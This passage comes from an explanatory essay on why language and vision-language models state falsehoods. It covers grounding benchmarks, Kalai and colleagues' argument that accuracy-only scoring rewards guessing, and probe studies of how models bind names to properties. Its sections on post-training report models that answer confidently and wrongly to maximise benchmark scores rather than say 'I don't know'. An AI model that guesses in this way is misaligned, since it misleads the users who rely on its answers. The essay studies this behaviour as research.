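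Better use of the image reduces these errors. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) changed the order in which a model processes the patches and which other patches each one can use information from. The model's accuracy on the three collections rose by 5.48, 7.86 and 6.70 percentage points.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing grounding itself. Ordinary training rewards a vision-language model only for the text it produces. The paper adds a reward for connecting each image patch with the word for what it shows, so that the vector of a patch with a dog in it points towards "dog". This raised accuracy on POPE, even when the researchers trained the model on a different task, finding the object that a phrase describes. Ordinary training on that task lowered the model's accuracy on POPE.

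This is good evidence that a tighter connection between words and things prevents false claims that a visible kind of object is present. Checking such a claim takes little more than recognising the object. POPE only asks whether objects are present, so a model could answer every question correctly and still wrongly report that the horse was leading Ruth.

### The same words in a different order

In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, a test for this kind of mistake. It has 400 sets, each with two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one set, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that only checks for plants and a lightbulb will find them in both pictures, so it can't tell which caption goes with which picture.

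To pass a set completely, a model has to choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Random guessing passes about 17% of the time. People passed 85.5% of the sets. CLIP, the model that learned to match pictures with captions, passed 8%, and none of the models in the original study did better than chance on this measure.

In 2023, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published ARO, a larger test with more than 50,000 items that scores properties and relations separately. In the property items, a model chooses between captions such as "the paved road and the white house" and "the white road and the paved house". In the relation items, the captions swap the participants, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored about 60% on both parts, while another model, BLIP, scored 88% on properties but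 only 59% on relations.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to CLIP's training, which required it to pick out a photograph's caption from among the captions of other photographs. Those captions usually described entirely different things, so CLIP could succeed by recognising the objects and ignoring word order. When the researchers trained it further with scrambled versions of the correct captions among the wrong answers, its score rose to about 80% on relations and 70% on properties. The extra training improved the model's use of word order, while its grasp of individual words such as "horse" and "grass" had already been good enough.

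Some ARO questions can be answered without the picture. For example, a model can reject a caption that says the grass is eating the horse because it is implausible. Later in 2023, the SugarCrepe paper, which introduced a test of the same name, showed that text-only models could beat vision-language models on ARO by choosing the more plausible caption. High scores on ARO may therefore overstate how well a model represents relations. Low scores are still informative, because a model that can use both the picture and the plausibility of the captions should do better.

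On Harnad's account, we should not expect grounding the vocabulary to solve this problem. In his dialogue with GPT-4, he applies grounding only to words that have referents, which he puts at 95% or more of the different words in a language. Word order is not a word, so someone could ground every noun, verb and adjective in the caption about the lightbulb without establishing what surrounds what.

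Models have since improved on Winoground. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*, also from 2023, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4V passed about 39% of the sets when it chose directly and about 59% when it first described each picture in words. The second procedure made the model put a whole situation into words before comparing it with the captions, but gave it no new images and no new connection between words and things.

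### Objects, colours and numbers in current models

An overall score may not show which kind of mistake a model makes, so some newer tests report several scores. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses MME-Hall, which separately scores whether a model can tell which objects are present, how many there are, where they are and what colour they are. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), Su, Lin and colleagues divided 2,876 questions about images into 21 abilities. They included a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly.

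The table shows how the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max, scored on the abilities closest to the four kinds of mistake. A model gets credit for a question if at least one of three attempts is right. The question counts are those that fit the published percentages.

| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
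| States and attributes | 15 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Colour | 156 | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Relations | 10 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 22.9% |

With ten questions, one answer moves the score by ten points, so we can't tell from the figures whether objects or relations are harder. The colour and counting groups are large enough to compare, and models clearly do worse on counting. None of the figures is an everyday error rate, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy. They also warn that a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the question or from faulty reasoning, not only from poor perception.

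Their examples of failures resemble the horse under the awning. One picture hides a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes. In three attempts each, four leading models called it a cat, a tiger or a fox. According to Su and colleagues, the models relied on local cues such as ear shape and stripe colour, and missed the overall outline. In another picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". All four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. They reported the usual word, which the context suggested, instead of the letters on the page.

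A good grasp of individual words may do little to prevent counting errors. One question asked how many rings in an image had exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer was 106, but the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. Nothing suggests that they mistook the rings for something else. To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of the rings so that it finds every matching one, counts it once and leaves out the others.

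Familiarity with a subject can make it harder for a model to count its parts. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered pictures of well-known subjects, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Models that knew the originals very well counted correctly in only about 17% of the altered pictures, and they tended to give the usual number. The rich connection between "Adidas" and the logo, which makes the brand easier to name, contributed to the error because it included the fact that the logo has three stripes.

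The best models now get most simple questions about images right, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

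On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%, with individual models between 80.5% and 92.4%. Small error rates add up quickly under this rule, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time.

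Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols, presumably because a model can't use reasoning to recover details it missed in the image. The connection between models and what they see could therefore still be improved. But the same five models succeeded at least once in every family of questions. A model that correctly reports the colours of letters on one attempt but not on the next has the concept of green but applies it unreliably. A user who sees only one answer has no sign of whether that attempt succeeded.

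### Does seeing help with facts that no picture shows?

Most of the facts people ask about, such as Kalai's birthday, are not visible in any photograph. Learning from images might still help indirectly if it gave a model better concepts that made its answers more accurate even when a question came without a picture.

The evidence that visual grounding improves what a model can do with language alone is mixed. In 2021, Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick compared two vision-language models with versions trained only on text. They examined how the models represented words and tested them, without images, on questions about everyday physical situations. The models trained with images did not do significantly better. All the models were small by current standards, but the comparison tested the idea fairly directly.

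In the 2023 study *Sight Beyond Text*, Haoqin Tu and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to follow instructions about images. It then did better on TruthfulQA, a text-only test built around common misconceptions, than Meta's own chat version, which had learned from over a million human judgements. The researchers attributed the gain to the quality of the instructions in the training data, so good written examples might have had the same effect without the pictures.

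Other experiments test whether a model can recall a fact as well from a picture as from a name. A model may correctly say where a famous person was born when the question gives her name. If a photograph replaces the name, the model has to recognise her and then recall the same fact. In 2025, Ido Cohen and colleagues published results from PopVQA, a collection of such questions they built. PopVQA separates recognising the subject from answering the question, so that a failure to recognise someone doesn't count as a failure to recall a fact. Accuracy was still lower with pictures, by as much as 18% for some models.

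These models had matched the picture to the right person or place and had learned the fact in training. The error arose between identifying the subject and recalling the fact. Cohen and colleagues traced information through a model's layers and found that information from an image reaches the words of the question only in much deeper layers, which leaves few layers for recalling anything about the person.

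Constantin Venhoff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Too Late to Recall* (2025). They compared 14 vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from, and 11 of the 14 were worse at recalling facts. In the models whose recall fell most, the internal representation of the person or thing being asked about formed too late for the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. When the researchers took the representation that the text-only model forms from a name and inserted it into the vision-language model, recall improved. Recall also improved when the model reasoned in writing before answering, which lets it write down the name and continue from there.

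For this kind of question, the name was often a better starting point than the photograph, even though the photograph is in an obvious sense closer to the person. At best, either one leads to information the model has already stored.

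## Why do models state falsehoods about things they can name correctly?

A model can use a person's name to retrieve only the facts it has stored, and for most people those don't include a birthday. It could respond "I don't know", but DeepSeek-V3 made up dates when asked for Kalai's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers by arguing that pre-training produces models that invent certain kinds of facts, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. The team, three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, first posted this argument in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

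### Writing true statements and recognising them

The first step compares writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Kalai and colleagues call this second task *Is-It-Valid*, and they assume the training data contains no errors. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are plausible errors, each equally likely to be chosen. A classifier must label each statement as valid or as an error.

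Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives a probability to every statement it might write. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. The classifier labels a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

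Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier gets wrong. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It is zero if, for example, the statements that the model gives a probability above the threshold make up 60% of the text it learned from and 60% of what it writes. Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model wrote these statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

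The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. One is labeling an error as valid, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. Errors make up half of the test in equal shares, so each one is 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The model therefore writes this error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier may also label a valid statement as an error because the model gives it a low probability. Valid statements make up only half of the test, so these low-probability ones are twice as common in the source text as in the test. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the source text. There are only |*V*| valid statements, and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so few of those the model writes can be valid and the rest are errors.

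For example, suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so every date falls just below it and the classifier labels them all as errors. It mislabels only the correct date, but that date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

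A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only copies documents from error-free training data. But both are badly calibrated. The first writes "I don't know" far more often than people do, and the second gives no probability to true statements missing from its training data. Pre-training pushes models away from both behaviours.

### Birthdays that occur only once

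Kalai and colleagues also calculate how often a model can be expected to invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They assume that each question has one correct answer, that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct, and that the answers to different questions are independent. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training data may include "I don't know" but contains no errors, and that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the data.

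The result depends on the *singleton rate*, the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data divided by *N*, the total number of birthday statements, including any replies of "I don't know". Suppose there are 1,000 statements, of which 200 are about people who appear once each and 800 are about fifty celebrities. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although those 200 people make up 80% of everyone in the data.

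For birthdays, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model should therefore give a false date about a fifth of the time, less some corrections. But the correction for sample size is about 2.4 when *N* is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative for such a small collection. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them about people who occur once, the singleton rate is still 20%, but this correction shrinks to about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time, so the bound is close to the best possible.

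The errors in this calculation concern people whose birthdays never appear in the data. A model can memorise a date that appears only once, so it need not make errors about people who appear once. The singleton rate estimates how often users will ask about people missing from the data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one birthday statement at random, 20% of the time it will be the only one about that person, and the remaining data will not contain her birthday. A new question should therefore be about someone missing from the data about 20% of the time.

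When a person's date is missing from the training data, no learning method can do better than guessing it, because nothing in the data depends on that date.

The result applies to any method of learning from the data, including one that grounds every word perfectly. Grounding rules out none of the 365 possible dates, just as it ruled out no possibilities in the example of the three people and their jobs.

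Sometimes, however, the fact a model lacks is what a term refers to. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and the other two gave different wrong answers. Connecting the term to the right thing would have helped in this case.

Kalai and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between the singleton rate, calibration and false outputs. The bound also fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since nearly all capitals occur many times in the training data. But the bound is only a minimum for the error rate, and models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually occur in several places too.

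### Errors about facts that were in the data

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that are badly suited to a task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, so it may mix up publications that appeared repeatedly in its training data.

Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". But in both cases its only input is "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time. Neither more training data nor a better connection between "her" and women would help.

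Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a modern case. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data, so they attribute the improvement to a better method.

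Other questions are too hard for any practical method. If a cipher is secure, a model without the key can't guess the message better than chance, however well it understands the word "decrypt". It will almost always be wrong unless it declines to answer.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers often reduce false outputs through post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models makes further reduction difficult. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. To maximize its score, a model should therefore always answer, just as a student taking such an exam should never leave a question blank, because even a wild guess might earn a point.

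Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores conversations from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give 5 or 6 to a fair answer that contains factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user. Even there, an invented answer may score higher than "I don't know".

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without explaining the scoring, then added that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

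| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Someone choosing between the models by accuracy alone would prefer o4-mini.

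The two rows for GPT-5-mini are even more relevant to grounding, because the instruction to guess did not change the model's parameters and so left its words connected to the world exactly as well as before. Yet its share of wrong answers rose from about a fifth to more than three quarters. Declining to answer had therefore prevented false answers to over half of the questions without adding any grounding.

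### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how much a mistake costs. The instruction sets a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

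With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% confident in a date, its expected score for giving it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should write "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday loses almost 3 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues call it *behavioural calibration* when a model adjusts its answers to the threshold in this way. The model needs some idea of how likely it is to be right, and they cite evidence that models' internal activations carry this information. A model can also give a less specific answer. For example, it can correctly say that Kalai's birthday is in autumn instead of guessing a date, which would probably be wrong.

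Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the appeal of a method for reducing errors. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave the first answer if they did and no answer if they didn't. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores, because when a wrong answer loses one point, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

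| Model | Correct, normally | Wrong, normally | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check gives a model no new information about the world, but it removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers. It can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and it also suppressed some correct answers, so all four models lost accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers put the scoring rules in the question, the models with the check scored higher at every penalty they tried. (For a penalty of zero, they changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers.)

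However, stating the penalty did not make the models decline enough questions. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models earned a reward during training for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim about incentives more directly than an analysis of existing tests, because the experiment changed the incentives and measured the effect.

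*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a 50-question test in which a simple instruction alone was also enough to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined. GPT-3.5-turbo still answered three questions it should have declined. These are older models and the test is small. The test also counts any answer to such a question as a hallucination, even a true one.

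### Incentives or structure?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) offer what they call a structural rebuttal of OpenAI's explanation. That explanation, by Kalai and colleagues, already gives structure a role, since its first step concerns what a model can learn from its data and it includes models that are badly suited to a task. But structure alone can't explain why GPT-5-mini was wrong 21% of the time in one case and 77% in another, since its structure was the same in both.

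Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises accuracy, but their proof does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers' pursuit of high scores. The decision to answer may also have identifiable causes inside the model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for them in the circuit behind answering instead of abstaining.

### Is some error unavoidable?

A different argument appears to show that no scoring system could eliminate false outputs. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that language models cannot learn all *computable* functions, which are the rules a computer program could follow to turn a question into an answer. One of these functions gives the true answers, and a model hallucinates if its answers differ from that function's. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model used as a general problem solver will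 inevitably hallucinate.

Proofs of this kind typically use a *diagonal argument*. The proof starts with a set of models that a program can list, and pairs each model with its own yes-or-no question. It defines the true answer to each question as the opposite of the paired model's answer. A computer can calculate these true answers by running each model and reversing its answer. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least its own question.

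Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates. It could use a calculator for sums, look up a limited list of other questions in a database, such as the symbols of chemical elements, and respond "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary for general readers, they write that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions cannot be answered.

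The two results are compatible because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the true answer, so "I don't know" is a hallucination when the true answer is "yes". Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. The diagonal argument therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that a model must say something false.

The argument also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. The example defines the truth specifically so that the models get it wrong, and the questions they fail on might be ones nobody would ever ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues reply similarly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They accept that errors are unavoidable in principle, but deny that this explains the problems people have with language models in practice.

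In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), Cossio draws the stronger practical conclusion that outside help, such as document search and human review, is indispensable because the theorem implies that models cannot eliminate their own hallucinations. But a language model connected to a searchable database is still a computer program, so the theorem applies to the combination too. Search can still be very useful because it can supply facts that were missing from the training data.

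*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable because a model in an open world will meet situations unlike those it learned from. This is closer to the everyday problem than a diagonal argument is, but a model that recognised an unfamiliar situation could still decline to answer.

The Is-It-Valid bound applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues think it should, because a chatbot that admits ignorance will write "I don't know" more often than its training text did. The bound is therefore a reason to expect false outputs from a model that has only been pre-trained, but it does not prove that a finished chatbot must produce them.

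Better grounding of words would not avoid either result. Xu and colleagues compare a model's answers with the correct ones, and Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities of true and false statements. Neither comparison depends on what connects the words to things in the world.

### How often current models get facts wrong

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures false answers with difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and business, which models must answer from memory. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) because most tests reward guessing. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct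 ones.

Models have improved a lot since then. The table shows results for the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of the test without the questions that had become too easy. The percentage of wrong answers is the percentage of correct answers minus the main score.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
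|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Harder | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, even on the harder questions. Its share of declined or partial answers stayed the same, so the reduction came from more correct answers. When it did not answer correctly, it was still more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline or answer in part.

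Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon a "hallucination rate" of 4%, the lowest of any models. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model with a 4% rate that answered 60% of the questions correctly would give wrong answers to only 1.6% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of about 57%, because it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, including 12% to which it gave wrong answers.

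A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%, presumably because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. Artificial Analysis measured 1% for another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, on the original question set.

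## Do models represent whole propositions as well as concepts?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model invents a birthday because it lacks the fact and is rewarded for guessing. In a 2025 conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested instead that models don't represent facts at all. *Language Without Propositions* takes this conversation as its starting point. Pinker said that neural networks blend things that tend to go together in their training data, so their output is always plausible but not always factual. He said the systematic reason is that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition".

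Mácha turns this remark into a thesis about the main cause of false outputs, the *truth representation problem*. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only whole propositions can be true or false. He concludes that truth cannot guide a model's output, because nothing in the model could be true. He distinguishes this from the *truth source problem*, which is that neither training data nor users' prompts reliably supply truths. On his view, a model trained only on truths could still produce falsehoods, because it might fail to represent them.

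Whether Mácha is right depends partly on what counts as representing a proposition. His standard is strict. It requires a separate unit that has a truth value, is linked to a checkable state of affairs, and can be found and changed by itself. Most people know that Paris is in France, but nobody has shown that their brains store this fact in a separate unit. Most experiments use a looser standard. They test whether a model's internal activity differs depending on which proposition a text expresses, and whether the model uses that difference when it answers.

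### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Chalmers distinguishes *conceptual interpretability*, which aims to find out which concepts an AI system is using, such as "cat" or "election", from *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find out which propositions it represents and what attitude it takes to each. If we know only that a system is using the concepts "kill" and "humans", we can't tell whether it represents an order to kill people or a ban on killing them. Even if we know the whole proposition, we may also need to know whether the system has it as a goal, as a description of how things are, or as a supposition it is reasoning from.

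One popular tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, mainly finds concepts. It is a small network that re-encodes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, using a huge set of units of which only a few are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic built one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, about 100 of them active at any moment. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, such as Rwanda, neuroscience or Rosalind Franklin. Chalmers thinks that some units may even stand for whole propositions, for example that a piece of code is unsafe. But he rules out a separate unit for every proposition, because a thousand people and a thousand jobs need only 2,000 concepts but give a million propositions about who does what.

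Suppose a model reads that Ruth is a nurse and Omar is a physicist. A list of its active concepts would contain Ruth, Omar, nurse and physicist, and the list would be the same if their jobs were swapped. To represent the difference, the model must also bind each job to the right person.

### How a model binds names to properties

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with very short texts. In one two-sentence example, Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. A model asked for Bob's city should answer Bangkok. It can't have learned this in training, because the researchers paired the names and countries themselves, so the pairing must be somewhere in its activations for this text.

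They found that models use something like matching luggage labels:

1. While processing the first sentence, the model adds a labelling vector to the vector for "Alice".
2. It adds a corresponding labelling vector to the vector for "France".
3. "Bob" and "Thailand" receive another pair of corresponding labels.
4. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label corresponds to Bob's.

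Each activation is thus approximately a sum of two parts:

activation for "Alice" = vector for Alice + label of the first pair

The label contains nothing about Alice or France, so it should be possible to move it to another name. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt compared the activations of first-mentioned and second-mentioned names across many texts with different names, so that the names averaged out and only the difference between the labels remained. They then used this difference to swap labels inside LLaMA-30B without changing the text. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text.

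| Labels that the researchers swapped | Right about the first person | Right about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The two countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| The two names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of labels made the model place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping both sets restored the right answers, because the two changes cancel out. When the researchers added random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 97% or more, so the effect did not come from just disturbing the network. Changing the positions of the words' activations also made little difference, so the model was not simply pairing each name with the nearest country.

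This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's remark. The researchers changed which propositions the model's answers expressed while keeping all four concepts the same, so something in the model corresponds to Alice living in France rather than Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model in the two families they examined, LLaMA and Pythia. On one question-answering task, however, they found that models bound things in a different way.

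### Reading propositions from activations

If labels show which words belong together, researchers should be able to use them to read out whole propositions. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. For the input "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." their method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations alone.

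The method starts with four *probes*, small classifiers each trained to read one kind of information from a model's activations. There is one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. At each token, a probe either picks an item from its list or outputs "none". The method then pairs each detected country, job or food with the name whose label corresponds best to its own. The kind of item determines the relation, since a job can only go with WorksAs and a country with LivesIn.

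Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that carries the labels. They erased the difference between the labels in a text about two people, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to guesses. They then calculated which small changes to the activations would restore the right answers. Those changes mostly lay within 50 of the 5,120 dimensions.

The researchers built their probes from passages of simple sentences giving the country, job and favourite food of two people, so each passage contains six propositions. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the passages as short stories and then translate them into Spanish. The table compares the probes with the simpler method of asking the model questions about the passage. "Overlap" is the number of propositions that appear in both the correct list and the method's list, divided by the number that appear in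 either.

| Passages | All six right, probes | All six right, asking | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The columns for six right answers look much worse than the overlap because one mistake makes a whole passage count as wrong. A method that gets five propositions right and one wrong still has an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71. Much of the drop in Spanish may come from the food probe, which found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories.

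When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 binding dimensions with 50 random ones, the four probes still identified almost all the names, countries, jobs and foods in the simple passages, but the overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Assigning each item to a person by coin toss would do about as well, since on average three of the six propositions would be right and three wrong, for an overlap of 3/9. So about half of the statements the method built from mostly correct concepts were false.

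The probes work only in a small setting with fixed lists of at most 60 items and three relations. When a passage mentioned three people, the measure of matching labels did not clearly separate the second from the third. The result still matters for Mácha's thesis because Feng and colleagues also tested situations in which the model's answers contradicted the passage, and the propositions they decoded often remained faithful to the passage. In those cases, the model had represented the right proposition, and the error arose later, as it produced the answer.

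### What happens when the facts change

The facts in a passage about Alice and Bob stay true throughout, but many texts describe changes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The task was then to identify the contents of one box.

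Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B keeps a running list of what is in every box, as a person might, by training probes on the last token before the answer. The probes correctly identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. When they only had to detect whether an object was in the box that the question asked about, they were right nearly 90% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. The researchers found no running list earlier in the text either. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information only when it reaches the question.

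A model can therefore answer correctly about Box 1 without representing the full state of the boxes. That need not cause errors, since a person who looks up a phone number when she needs it can be as accurate as one who knows the whole directory. But the way models handled removals did cause errors. Probes could read the correct proposition, that this jar had left this box, from the activations for "Remove the jar from Box 2", most clearly at the token for the box's number. Yet when Tang and colleagues erased this information at that token, the model's answers did not change. A cruder signal at the token for "jar" did affect the answers, by making the model less likely to name a jar whichever box the question was about.

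This shortcut gives the right answers in the standard test because each object occurs only once. The researchers therefore wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the instruction removes one | 56% | 27% |
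| The instructions remove a peach from one box and put it in another | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the crude signal brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the signal caused them. Erasing it helped less with the third kind, where the model must also keep the instructions in order.

The model's concepts of a hat and a box were sound in these cases, but it attached "removed" to the hat instead of to the hat's being in a particular box. Mácha's thesis predicts this sort of error, although the correct proposition was present in the activations. The error shows that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, so researchers also need to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

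### Is there a direction for truth?

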